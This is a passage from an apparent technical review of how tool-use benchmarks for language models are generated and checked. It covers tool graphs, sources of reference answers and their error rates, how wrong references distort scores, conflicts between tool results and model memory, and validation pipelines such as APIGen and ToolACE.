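p = exp(ℓ_yes/T) / (exp(ℓ_yes/T) + exp(ℓ_no/T))

T is a constant that adjusts how confident the probabilities are. An arrow exists if p is at least a chosen threshold τ.

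They checked the method against TaskBench's three graphs. On the Hugging Face tools, 81% of the predicted arrows were real, and the method found 75% of the real ones. The multimedia results were similar (85% and 77%). Both figures were about 98% on the everyday services, but this is little evidence that the method works. Every possible arrow in that graph is correct, so predicting them all would score 100%, and the threshold was only 0.02.

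If 81% of arrows are real and the errors are independent, a chain of three arrows is sound only about 53% of the time. Guo and colleagues therefore use a beam search instead of random sampling. The search extends paths one arrow at a time and keeps the B best at each depth, scoring each path by the sum of its arrows' probabilities. The sum favours reliable arrows, but the product would be a better score because a chain fails if any arrow in it is false. For example, a path with probabilities 0.98 and 0.40 has a higher sum than a path with 0.68 and 0.68 (1.38 against 1.36), but the chance that both its arrows are real is lower (39% against 46%).

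Preferring safe arrows also makes the questions less varied. In the combined graph of 197 tools and 13,137 arrows, the sampled pieces covered 92% of the kinds of tool but only 48% of the kinds of link. Asking about every pair of tools is slow too, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. Forty tools took about three and a half hours, and at the same speed 197 would take three and a half days.

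Matching can add false arrows and miss real ones. *ToolWeave* (2026) gives an example of a false arrow, from a tool that returns a hotel's ID to one that takes an ID to reserve a restaurant. *EnvFactory* (2026) gives an example of missing arrows. A tool that deletes all of a user's notes has no inputs or outputs, so matching gives it no arrows, although its place in the order of calls matters. *EnvFactory* uses a language model to add the missing logical links and remove the false ones. *In-N-Out* (2025) relies on experts to mark which output fills which parameter, on the grounds that matching by type or keyword often joins incompatible tools.

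Two newer test sets base their links between tools on evidence that the links work in practice. *FinMCP-Bench* (2026), which covers financial tools, takes its links from existing multi-tool samples. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) covers 2,318 public-data tools and keeps a link only if the two calls run successfully in sequence. Running the calls also showed that a single call may return anything from no records to hundreds of thousands, which is not apparent from the tool descriptions. So there is often no single value to pass to the next call, and a question has to specify which record to use.

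### TRAJECT-Bench and VAKRA

In *TRAJECT-Bench*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) divided the work between people and a model according to how hard each part was. They started with RapidAPI services in ten domains, including travel, finance and music, and removed tools that failed, returned trivial output or duplicated others. They also ran the tools and added what they found to the descriptions. One tool's description said little more than "get price", and they learned only by calling it that it returns at most 50 items per page. The finished set has 1,228 tools and 5,670 questions, with trajectories that use from three to more than ten tools.

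For parallel questions, people describe a type of task, such as booking flights and a place to stay. A model then picks a given number of tools and fills in all the arguments, and no call may depend on another. For sequential questions, He and colleagues found it difficult for a model to propose a correct chain directly, so they built a directed tool graph and chose the chains by hand, for example from a city to a hotel's location to the hotel's details. Each chain is a template that states which output fills which input. The model only adds details such as the city and writes the question, five times per template.

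Each parallel trajectory comes with two wordings. The easy one states the action and its settings, such as sorting hotels by review score. The hard one asks for "hotels with good record" and leaves the model to infer the action and settings. Because the reference calls are the same, any gap in scores between the two should come from the wording. But the gap can reflect ambiguity as well as difficulty. A good record might mean high ratings or a clean safety history, so a model could reasonably choose a safety filter. He and colleagues used automatic checks and human inspection to reduce such ambiguity.

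Naik and colleagues get much of their structure from an existing dataset, BIRD-SQL, which pairs questions about real databases with queries in SQL, the standard database language. From it they made more than 8,000 working functions in 62 domains. Like ToolHop's, these functions run on the tester's own machine. Each domain has 116 tools on average, and the largest has 328.

Their arrows connect questions and depend on actual values instead of types. An arrow runs from question A to question B if the answer to A is a value that B requires as input. In the running example, an arrow would run from "Who developed the Hornsby engine?" to "When was Herbert Akroyd Stuart born?" because the answer to the first is the name in the second. To avoid confusing two things with the same name, they match each name to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

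A program then walks the graph depth first, following a chain as far as it can before backing up. It draws the number of hops at random, with a 10% chance of one, 60% of two and 30% of three. A language model merges the separate questions into one that leaves out the intermediate answer, as in "When was the developer of the Hornsby engine born?" Another model checks that the merged question needs every hop, sounds natural and has an answer in the tool results. The pipeline rewrites a failed question up to twice before discarding it. People later reviewed a small sample. Naik and colleagues also made questions that combine these functions with document search, some with rules about which sources a model may use.

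The finished test has far fewer long chains than the hop weights alone would have produced. Those weights would have made about a third of its 869 multi-hop questions three hops long. The questions actually need at least two calls each and 2.04 on average, so fewer than 40 of them can need more than two. Naik and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the data contained few longer chains, or the merged questions were too awkward to pass the checks. In either case, the set is a good test of passing one result to another call, but it has few questions that test longer chains.

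### Question first or tools first

The two orders of work can produce the same item. For example, sampling the chain from inventor_lookup through birth_date to weekday, starting with the Hornsby engine, leads to ToolHop's question about Akroyd Stuart. The two orders differ in what a team gets without extra work and what it has to check.

An arrow means that two tools fit together, but a person may have no reason to use both. The chain that ends in translate would produce a question about the French name of the weekday on which somebody was born. A generator can word that question smoothly but can't give it a purpose. Starting from a question doesn't guarantee a purpose either, since few people need to know the weekday on which an engine's inventor was born. The approach He and colleagues use for parallel questions seems best for naturalness, because they start with things people do and then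 choose tools.

The main strength of the tool graph is control over the structure of questions. A team that wants a depth of three and a width of two can sample the chain twice, once for Akroyd Stuart and once for Diesel. A team that starts from existing questions is limited to their structures, which in ToolHop are all chains. But the model being tested sees only the question, so it may not need every call the sampler planned. If the generator writes "Herbert Akroyd Stuart, who developed the Hornsby engine", the first lookup becomes unnecessary and the depth falls from three to two. A large toolset may also contain a shortcut, such as a biography tool that returns the inventor and the date of birth in one call. Shortcuts are less of a concern in ToolHop because its lists have no spare tools.

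If the question is written before the tools, its answer is written with it, and a tool may merely repeat that answer. Starting from the tools makes the answer whatever the calls return, which is why Lu and colleagues changed the order of the last steps. A model first explores real tools along the arrows and records each result, then writes a question whose answer is among those results. The calls have already worked, and the stored answer is certain to match what the tools returned, but the question may allow other answers. If Richard Hornsby & Sons had made two oil engines, a question about "the oil engine" would have two possible answers, and the model would have recorded only one.

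### A hidden graph of invented functions

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) introduces FuncBenchGen, a framework from Megagon Labs that gives up naturalness in exchange for control by using no real tools or facts. At test time, a program invents a graph of functions, gives the model some starting values, and asks for the value of one target variable. The model sees the functions' descriptions but not the graph, so it has to work out the order of calls itself.

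Four settings control the difficulty:

- the number of core functions, which the solution requires
- the depth of the graph
- the number of connected distractors, which accept a core function's output but lead nowhere useful
- the number of disconnected distractors, which have no link to the solution

The program first builds a chain of the required depth. It then adds the remaining core functions at random places, each feeding into a function already in the graph, without creating loops or making the graph deeper. Finally, it adds the distractors. Maekawa and colleagues measure depth by counting arrows, so five core functions form a star at depth one, with four functions feeding the target, and a single chain at depth four.

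Functions have random names such as func_yep, so a model can't guess the order of calls from them. Each input and output has a type and a subtype, and an output links to an input when both match. Every variable has a random three-digit value. A function returns the right output only if it receives exactly the right inputs. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number without an error message. The weekday tool in ToolHop's chain behaves much the same way when it receives an invented date.

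With this design, no model can have seen the functions in training. The right answer is known because the program chose the values, and a model that guesses has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct. The design can't test whether a model understands a vague request or a badly written description, because it uses matching labels in place of both.

Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models on graphs with 5, 10 or 20 core functions. They varied the depth and generated five graphs for each combination of settings. Their description of the set-up gives 0, 10, 20 or 40 distractors, though one caption has 0, 5, 10 and 20. A model could make at most twice the necessary number of calls. These are the shares of tasks solved:

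| Model | 5 core functions | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the success rates are out of date, but how they fall as calls are added is more interesting. If each call had a fixed chance of success, doubling the number of calls would square the success rate. GPT-5's rate at 20 functions is almost exactly the 14.6% predicted by squaring its 38.2% at 10. But that 38.2% is far below the 52.6% predicted from its rate at 5, so something besides the number of calls makes the larger graphs harder. Maekawa and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason step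 by step beat general-purpose ones throughout. This is mostly true, but at five functions Qwen3, a reasoning model, did no better than GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini.

Depth is one reason. With ten core functions, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of the graphs at depth one and fewer than 30% at depths of four to eight. GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3 all recovered slightly when the graph was close to a single chain. A chain leaves fewer decisions about what to call next, which may explain why the models did worst on graphs that were both deep and branching.

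Distractor functions that could accept a value from the solution path lowered scores far more than unrelated ones did, and GPT-5 did slightly better with unrelated functions than with none. This supports the earlier worry about obviously irrelevant spare tools in generated test sets. On the smallest graphs with distractors, GPT-5's score fell below 20% when Maekawa and colleagues set it to think as little as possible.

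Because the program knows every value, it can also classify each failed call without a judge. Models almost never called a nonexistent function or gave the wrong number of inputs. Depending on the model, 67% to 81% of failed calls used a variable whose value the model had not yet found, and nearly all the rest used a wrong value for a variable it had already found. Megagon Labs' *When Strong LLMs Fail at Tool Use* describes the weakness as brittle state tracking. The counts suggest that calling functions too early was the larger part of it, the same mistake that Qwen2.5 made in ToolHop's Operation Lighthouse question. In one case of a wrong value, GPT-5 passed a distractor's output to a core function, although it had obtained the correct value four calls earlier.

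As a simple fix, Maekawa and colleagues had each function return its result along with a list of every value found so far. The list gives the model no new information. On graphs with five core functions and up to 40 connected distractors, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The design implies 80 attempts in each condition, so successes rose from 50 to 65. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3 improved little or got slightly worse.

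## Where the reference answers come from and when they can be trusted

For the functions that Maekawa and colleagues invented, the right answer is whatever value the program assigned. But most items mention real people, prices or places, so a reference answer can be judged by whether it is true in the real world or by whether it matches what the item's tools return.

Suppose the birth-date tool in the Akroyd Stuart question returned 29 January 1864, one day late. A model that passes this date to the weekday tool gets Friday. The model fails if the reference answer is Thursday, taken from a biography, but passes if the team ran the calls and stored Friday as the answer. A model that corrects the date from memory answers Thursday, so it passes in the first case and fails in the second.

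A test of whether answers are true needs reference answers from a source independent of the generator, such as a patent record or a calculation. It also needs a date for any fact that can change, and tools that return true results, because a model can hardly reach a true answer from false ones. A test of whether answers are consistent with the tools' results needs tools that give every model the same result for the same call, and reference answers obtained by running the calls. Its questions should also be clearly about the tools' records, such as the room price listed in a booking system, rather than about facts that don't depend on the tools, such as Akroyd Stuart's birthday.

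Consistency is easier to guarantee, and it is enough to test whether a model can choose tools and pass values between them, but not whether it gives people correct answers.

### The generator's memory

The easiest way to get a reference answer is to have the generator write it along with the question. The generator then relies on what it learned in training, which is usually reliable for famous facts but much less reliable for an obscure engineer's birthday. Its mistakes are hard to spot because they are plausible names and dates. If the generator also writes the answer into the tool's code, the tool returns the same mistake and the item appears to work.

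In reviews of model-written answers, mostly outside tool use, about 1% to 20% were wrong. *DisastQA* (2026), a benchmark on disaster management, reports factual errors in 15–20% of the items that language models drafted. People corrected the errors before release, and experts rewrote the reference answers to all the open-ended questions.

*X-Coder* (2026) reports a lower error rate for programming tasks made for training, which its pipeline had already checked automatically. Reviewers found wrong reference solutions in 19 of the 150 tasks they examined (12.7%). With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 19%. The expected outputs in the tasks' tests were wrong equally often. In 94% of those cases, the task didn't specify an input and output format, which led to tests that expected empty output. A simple filter can remove such tests.

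The lowest error rate comes from mathematics. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) used several models to check newly written problems in the style of two existing sets. People then judged 99 of 100 sampled items accurate for each set. The checks explain some of the difference, since DisastQA's figure is for raw drafts. The subject probably explains some too, because several models can recompute a sum independently but may all have learned the same wrong date.

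### An invented world

Some test questions rely on data that exists only in their own tools. One item in a public dataset of generated tool-use questions asks for the total cost of a three-night trip to Paris from 15 October 2023. The model has to find the cheapest flight and a hotel under $150 a night within 2 km of the Eiffel Tower. The stored answer is "$720". The flights and hotels are entries in a short Python file, so the only way to check the total is to see whether the file's functions lead to $720.

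The stored total of $720 may be wrong. The file includes two flights to Paris on that date, at $300 and $280. The $280 flight would leave $440 for three nights, or $146.67 a night, which is an odd price for a hotel. The $300 flight would leave $420, exactly $140 a night, but it isn't the cheapest. If all prices are in whole dollars, the stored total can be right only if the file also has a flight at $273, $276 or $279. It seems more likely that the generator used the wrong flight in its sum. Running the functions would settle this in a second. An invented world is a good source only when the team takes the answer from that run, not from the generator's own arithmetic.

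Questions about an invented world also need a fixed date. Another question in the same dataset asks when a hold on a library book will expire. It doesn't give today's date, and the stored answer is 10 October 2023. That answer stays correct only if the code fixes the date. If the code reads the computer's clock, the answer became wrong the day after it was written.

Stored code at least gives every model the same environment. Castellani and colleagues' simulated tools generate details that are not in their written record, so two models that explore different parts of a task may be working with different facts.

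### A program or database query

A program can also compute the answer from data that existed before the question. NESTFUL does this with arithmetic. VAKRA (Naik et al.) does it with real databases, and takes its questions and SQL queries from BIRD-SQL. Running a query guarantees that the answer agrees with the database, but the query may not match the question.

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, measured how often benchmark items contain annotation errors. An AI agent tested each reference query piece by piece against the database, and people with SQL expertise checked every problem it reported. They then looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same database. They found errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) in an official subset of BIRD's development questions, and in 76 of the 121 items with public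 reference queries (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark with longer queries.

People wrote these queries, and the teams reviewed them. BIRD used double-blind annotation followed by expert review. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of its examples in one round of checking and 5% in the next, so the review must have seemed nearly complete.

Jin and colleagues sort the errors into four kinds. One item can have several, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

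| Kind of error | Share of faulty BIRD items | Share of faulty Spider items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query misreads the data | 58% | 58% | Questions about schools also count school districts |
| Query's logic differs from the question | 29% | 49% | "Greater than" becomes "greater than or equal to" |
| Question is ambiguous | 30% | 24% | Two tables hold a "diagnosis", and the question doesn't say which one it means |
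| Annotator lacks subject knowledge | 11% | 12% | Enrolment in "grades 1 through 12" includes kindergarten |

Not all of these errors make the stored answer wrong. One BIRD query for the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix sorts lap times as text, so an eleven-minute lap would count as faster than a two-minute one. The database had no lap that long, so the faulty query still returned the right driver. Jin and colleagues had to add a made-up lap of 11:00.365 to expose the mistake. An execution check would have passed this item, because the reference query ran without errors and its result matched the stored one.

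The audit covered BIRD's own questions, not VAKRA's versions of them, so its error rates don't apply directly to VAKRA. The effect of a faulty query in VAKRA also depends on the kind of tool. In 1,597 of the test questions, each tool does most of the computation itself. If the faulty query is inside such a tool, every model that calls it gets the stored answer, even though that answer is wrong. Another 1,946 test questions offer general tools for filtering and aggregating, and the model has to rebuild the query from them. A model that correctly leaves out the school districts can then get a different result from the reference answer and be marked wrong.

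Naik and colleagues had three annotators score 60 of their multi-hop questions from each of two settings. In one setting 87% of the questions met the standard for high quality, and in the other 96% did. The five criteria included logical consistency and whether a question gives away its answer, but not whether the original SQL query was correct. We can therefore learn little from these results about the errors that Jin and colleagues found.

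### Documents

A reference answer can also come from a text that supports it. Chen and colleagues take ToolForge's answers from existing datasets, so the answers don't depend on the memory of the model that writes the conversation. They reflect the text of Wikipedia, or some other collection, as it was when the dataset's makers copied it.

The source text can be wrong, and it can change. If the tested model searches a newer copy than the one the annotators read, it may find a corrected birth date and be marked wrong. Careful wording helps when the fact itself changes. The answer to who succeeded Emir Nawaf of Kuwait after his death in December 2023 will stay the same, but the answer to who the emir is now would change with the next succession.

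Two sources can also disagree about the same fact. VAKRA combines databases with documents, and Naik and colleagues had a language model remove every document that could answer one of the database questions. They also dropped document questions that the databases could answer. Each sub-question then has a single source, which makes marking easier but means that a model can't check one source against another, as a careful person would.

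### A live service

A live service is the best source for the current temperature in London, but a reference answer stored from it may be out of date within the hour. The services that Qin and colleagues collected from RapidAPI belong to other companies, which can change the data or shut the services down. If two models are tested a month apart, the gap between their scores may partly reflect changes in the data.

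Slow changes also make stored answers wrong. If 2% of the answers that are still correct became outdated each month, more than a fifth would be wrong after a year (1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.215), even if all of them were correct when stored.

One way to keep reference answers from going out of date is to freeze the data and run the service locally, as Naik and colleagues do with their databases. The test then measures agreement with an old copy, so the question should include the date of that copy. Another way is to store the reference calls instead of the answer and run them again each time a model is tested. This keeps the answer current, but if the service returns a false value, the new reference answer is also false. Questions about settled past values, such as a closing price on a given day, avoid most of these problems but leave out much of what people use live services for.

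### How errors add up along a chain

A multi-hop question is fully right only if the answer to every step is right. If each has the same chance p of being right, and the errors are independent, a chain of n steps is fully right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, that is 86% for three steps and 70% for seven. ToolHop's mix of lengths shows what this would mean for a whole test:

| Steps | Questions in ToolHop | Chains fully right if p = 0.95 | Chains fully right if p = 0.99 |
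|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 428 | 86% | 97% |
| 4 | 353 | 81% | 96% |
| 5 | 136 | 77% | 95% |
| 6 | 10 | 74% | 94% |
| 7 | 68 | 70% | 93% |
| All | 995 | 82% | 96% |

These figures show how accurate each step has to be for the whole chain to be right. To get 95% of seven-step chains fully right, each step would have to be right 99.3% of the time. The figures are not measurements of ToolHop, whose rate of wrong sub-answers nobody seems to have published.

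The formula is probably too pessimistic for most real questions. A calculation step is almost never wrong if a program did it, so only the two lookups in the Akroyd Stuart question are at much risk of error, and at p = 0.95 the chain is right about 90% of the time. Errors also cluster within a chain. A generator that confuses two engineers may get both the name and the birth date wrong, which makes one chain wrong instead of two.

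Parallel chains also add to the risk, which depends on the number of facts rather than the depth of the graph. The question about Akroyd Stuart and Diesel has a depth of three, just like the question about Akroyd Stuart alone, but it has four lookups, and the chance that all four are right falls to 81%.

In a test of consistency, a false intermediate result need not invalidate an item. If the tools return the false date 29 January 1864 and the reference answer is Friday, the day of the week for that date, the item works as designed. The item breaks only when the tool result and the reference answer come from different sources. If the tool returns the false date but the reference answer, "Thursday", comes from a biography, a model can pass only by disregarding the tool or making a mistake.

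### What wrong answers do to scores

Let e be the share of items with a wrong reference answer, and let a be a model's accuracy on the other items. On the items with a wrong reference, let m be the chance that the model gives that same wrong answer. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + m·e

The first term counts right answers that match a right reference, and the second counts mistakes that match a wrong one. With e = 0.15, two models with a = 0.90 and a = 0.80 score as follows:

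| Model | a | m | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.90 | 0 | 0.765 |
| Weaker, with different mistakes from the generator's | 0.80 | 0 | 0.680 |
| Weaker, sharing the generator's mistakes half the time | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.755 |

When neither model shares the generator's mistakes, both scores fall but the order stays the same, and the gap narrows from 10 points to 8.5. When the weaker model shares half of them, the gap is one point, which could be due to chance in a test of a thousand items. The weaker model would rank first if it shared more than 57% of the mistakes.

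The true gap is then much wider than the gap in scores. The weaker model gives a false answer to at least half of the items with a wrong reference, so its true accuracy is at most 0.755. If the stronger model is right on 90% of all items, the true gap is at least 14.5 points. A perfect model would score 0.85 on this test, and a model could score higher only by repeating some of the mistakes in the references.

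The generator and its close relatives are the most likely to have a high m, since they were trained on much the same text. This is a good reason for caution when a company's model does unusually well on questions that another of its models wrote and answered.

Correcting the scores afterwards requires an assumption that may not hold. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of automatic marking, corrects scores based on a language model's marks, using the rate at which those marks agree with human marks. This assumes that a prediction is as likely to agree with the model's mark when that mark is wrong as when it is right. Correcting for wrong reference answers requires a similar assumption. For example, dividing both scores by 0.85 assumes that m is zero. This gives 0.90 for the stronger model, which is correct, and 0.89 for the weaker one, which is at least 13 points too high.

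Checks on the judges don't reveal the problem either. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), a large set of model-written engineering questions, reports that it ranked seven models in the same order whichever of three LLM judges did the marking. But all three judges saw the same reference answers, so if those answers favoured one model, they would have done so with every judge.

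Jin and colleagues tested how correcting a benchmark's errors changes its leaderboard. They drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 publicly available systems on both versions. Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected set and four scored lower. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. The ranking on the original 100 questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but at only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected set.

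The systems that fell furthest were often those that had gained from wrong references. Contextual-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL, originally ranked first and second, each lost 14 answers that the original key had marked correct, more than any other system, and dropped to seventh and eleventh. MAC-SQL lost only three and rose from fourteenth to fifth. If all these losses were on the 48 corrected questions, m was about 29% for the two leaders and 6% for MAC-SQL. Jin and colleagues found that another system lost two answers because it had made the same mistake as the annotators, counting the same entry more than once.

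These numbers are rough because each of the 100 questions is worth a full point, so systems with close scores change places easily. Some losses may come from rewording, since Jin and colleagues changed the wording of 19 questions. They also revised each item for up to three rounds until they and their AI reviewer agreed, so the corrected key may lean towards the reviewer's interpretations. Even so, movements of nine places are hard to explain if wrong references hurt every system equally.

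BIRD tests query writing rather than tool calls. For tool use, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 496 model runs on four benchmarks, including BFCL. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 runs, or 18.5%. The causes included wrong reference answers and faults in the marking. The 18.5% isn't an estimate of e, because it includes disagreements with other causes and misses wrong references whenever the model would have failed anyway.

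### When the tool's result is false

When a tool returns a false result, the model can follow either that result or what it learned in training. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, call this a tool-memory conflict. They found it mostly in science and mathematics questions, and none of the remedies they tried, including special prompts and retrieved documents, resolved it reliably.

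Ye and colleagues saw a hint of such behaviour in ToolHop, where the Claude 3.5 models "do not fully rely on the answers returned by tools". When the models had to use tools, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet made an invalid call in 23.48% and 19.60% of the questions, compared with 9.45% for GPT-4o. They still answered 38.09% and 39.90% correctly, above the average of the 14 models tested, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the models' own knowledge. When tool use was optional, the two models did better, at 44.72% and 45.23%. But this evidence comes from failed calls, and an error message is easier to recognise as unreliable than a false result that looks normal.

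*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) ran that harder test on 14 models with three tools: web search, a second language model and a program that runs code. On average, the models adopted plausible falsehoods from each tool more than a third of the time, and from web search 68.0% of the time. They often gave up answers they had got right without tools in favor of the false results.

When two Qwen models adopted a false result from the code tool as their final answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of cases, respectively, and contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a falsehood included a warning to the user. Excluding Muse, which gave such warnings unusually often, the figure was 1.5%.

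How the information reaches the model seems to matter a great deal for code. Six models adopted false code output 40.2% of the time when the tool returned it, and 1.8% of the time when it appeared in the user's message. For web search, the rates were similar (75.4% from the tool and 77.4% from the user's message). The conditions differed in other ways, such as whether the model had any tools to call, so the contrast is only suggestive.

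Other studies found less damage, or damage in the opposite direction. After researchers falsified one tool result in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, models still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the judged runs, usually without mentioning the problem. Those runs had all succeeded before the change, and every later call returned accurate results, so the models could recover the correct information.

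*ToolGate* (2026) tested models that work with images and found that a false tool result turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). This figure is uncertain because two rounds of machine labelling disagreed on 35% of the rows. *When to Trust Tools?* describes mathematics models that keep to their own reasoning when a correct tool result contradicts it. Better models may not solve the problem, since *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports that stronger models deferred even more to a specialised prediction tool and gave up better answers of their own.

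### Whether overriding a false result is a failure

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) treats the value a tool returns as the correct answer. In 750 of its 1,000 tasks, which cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, that value contradicts what a model has probably memorised. A model passes if its answer uses the returned value. If it calls the tool but leaves the value out, the benchmark labels this "Result-Ignore", one of three kinds of failure on these tasks.

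An advantage of this design is that the answer shows whether the model used the tool, because the tool's value contradicts what the model already knows. If the two values matched, nobody could tell from the answer. Most of the 19 models followed the tool's result once they had called it. Grok-4.3, which had the best overall score, ignored the result in 1.74% of cases, and only the two Llama 3.1 models exceeded 6%. Models skipped the tool much more often than they ignored its result. Grok-4.3 skipped it in 11.80% of cases, and every other model did so more often.

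The rule fits some subjects better than others. It is sensible in finance, where a share price that a model remembers is months old and preferring it to a fresh quote is a serious mistake. Finance also had the highest rate of ignored results, with a median of 12.24% over 17 models, compared with 0.68% for cybersecurity. For a drug reference or a statute, however, the memorised value may well be correct and the invented one false. A model that refused to repeat a false dose would get the same label as one that relied on an old share price.

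Whether an override is a failure should therefore depend on what the question is about. If the fact exists only in the tools' records, like the price of the Paris trip, the tool is right by definition. If the fact is about the real world and changes quickly, the model should normally follow the tool, unless the result is impossible, such as a negative price. If the fact is settled, like Akroyd Stuart's birthday, a true answer shouldn't lose points because the tool was wrong. VAKRA's marking doesn't make this distinction. Naik and colleagues require the final answer to match the reference and to be based on the tools' responses, so a true answer from memory can fail both requirements.

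The objection to this approach is that a model can't always identify which facts are settled. A model that relies on its memory of a settled fact will sometimes be wrong, and a user who asked for a lookup can fairly expect to be told what it returned. That is a strong argument against silently overriding the tool, but a model can instead report the tool's value, point out that it conflicts with the model's memory, and explain which value its answer uses. Most items score only the final answer, so this warning earns no credit. Soni's labels might even penalise it, because they treat added values that the tool did not return as fabrication.

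Test designers can avoid much of this conflict by giving invented facts invented names, since a made-up company can have any share price without contradicting what a model learned in training. Where real names are necessary, the prompt can say which source the model should trust, although such instructions can also lower accuracy when the tool is right. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, telling six models to compare search results with their own knowledge reduced the adoption of false results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to verify conflicting results with further calls reduced adoption less, to 70.0%, but did not lower accuracy. Verification works only if a second tool can answer the same question, which ToolHop's one-tool-per-step design rules out.

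## Checking generated items before they are used

Removing a faulty item before the test is used is easier than correcting scores afterwards, because a correction requires assumptions about how models behave when the reference answer is wrong. Most pipelines start with the checks that need the fewest resources. A program checks the format and executes the reference calls, then a language model compares the result with the question, several models try to solve the item, and people review some or all of the remaining items.

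Two pipelines illustrate the early stages of checking. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Salesforce pipeline that checks format, execution and meaning. *ToolACE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Huawei pipeline that checks its data first with rules and then with language models. Both pipelines make training data, but the checks work the same way on test items.

### Format and schema

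APIGen's first check discards any output that a program can't read, that lacks a question or its calls, or that uses a function or argument missing from the tool descriptions. If a generator wrote the first call in the Akroyd Stuart item with the company but without the invention, a program would reject the item because the tool requires both. If the call named Maschinenfabrik Augsburg instead of Richard Hornsby & Sons, the item would be correctly formatted but wrong.

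ToolACE's rule layer goes a little further. It checks that the function is on the list, that every required parameter is present, and that each value matches the pattern in the tool description. Liu, Huang and colleagues present this as a way to establish that a call is executable without running it. They have no code to run, because a language model simulates the tools in ToolACE's dialogues. However, a date pattern would accept 30 February 1864, which a working tool for finding weekdays should reject.

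### Running the calls

APIGen does run its calls, and it tests the tools before it generates any questions. Liu, Hoang and colleagues started from the 16,464 functions that Qin and colleagues had collected for ToolLLM. They removed those with broken documentation, those without parameters and those that returned errors, which left 3,539, about one in five. They added 134 Python functions and had four models write items with these tools, aiming for 40,000 from each:

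| Generator | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed LLM judge | Kept | Judge's rejections as a share of the items it saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 | 32% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 | 6% |

The figures for the two smaller models look slightly off. The Mixtral-8x7B row adds up to 39,000, although its published pass rate is based on 40,000, and exactly 35,689 items reached the execution check for both models, which would be a strange coincidence. Even so, execution removed 43% of the well-formed items from DeepSeek-Coder and less than 9% of those from DeepSeek-V2, so the check matters far more for a weak generator than for a strong one. Liu, Hoang and colleagues released only the roughly 60,000 items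 from the two strongest models.

An execution check normally also compares the result with a stored answer. In APIGen, the stored answer to each question is the call itself, so there is no expected result to compare against, and a successful run shows only that the call works. A call that looks up the wrong city can still run successfully. Execution can also reject good items, for instance when a web service is temporarily down.

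APIGen's items are single-hop or parallel, so each call can run on its own. Chains need more care because one call depends on another's output. A pipeline could run the weekday tool with the stored date, 28 January 1864, and get Thursday. But this test would miss a mismatch between the tools, such as a birth-date tool that returns the date in words and a weekday tool that accepts only digits. Passing the real output of one call into the next would expose the problem, but it would also reject some items that a model could solve easily by rewriting the date. Running the chain both ways shows which items pass only with stored inputs, and those need either review by a person or a better tool description.

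### Asking a language model about the result

The third check is for meaning. APIGen gives a second language model the question, the available functions and the results. This model judges whether the calls serve the purpose of the question, whether the number of calls matches what the user wanted, and whether the results contain errors or are irrelevant. It catches, for example, an item whose question contains several requests when the results address only one.

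Liu, Huang and colleagues found that checking a whole item at once was too complex for a model and often gave poor results. ToolACE splits the task among three judges. The first looks for argument values that appear in neither the user's request nor the instructions. The second checks that the response completes the task and follows the user's constraints. The third compares the simulated tool results with the tool descriptions.

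Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Matters*, measured how much the form of the question affects a model's ability to find faults. They had ChatGPT check 50 items that they had already marked by hand. One fault was a missing detail, as when a user asks about "a famous actor" without naming one. When they asked ChatGPT directly whether a question was specific enough, it found 36% of the faulty ones. They then had it extract each value that the tools needed from the question and mark any that it couldn't find. A program counted an item as faulty if anything was missing, and this caught 84%. For wrong arguments, the same kind of change raised the share caught from 71% to 92%, though a few more of the alarms were false. Fifty items give only rough percentages, but the gap for missing details is too large to put down to chance. The ChatGPT version dates from 2023, so a current model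 would probably do better when asked directly.

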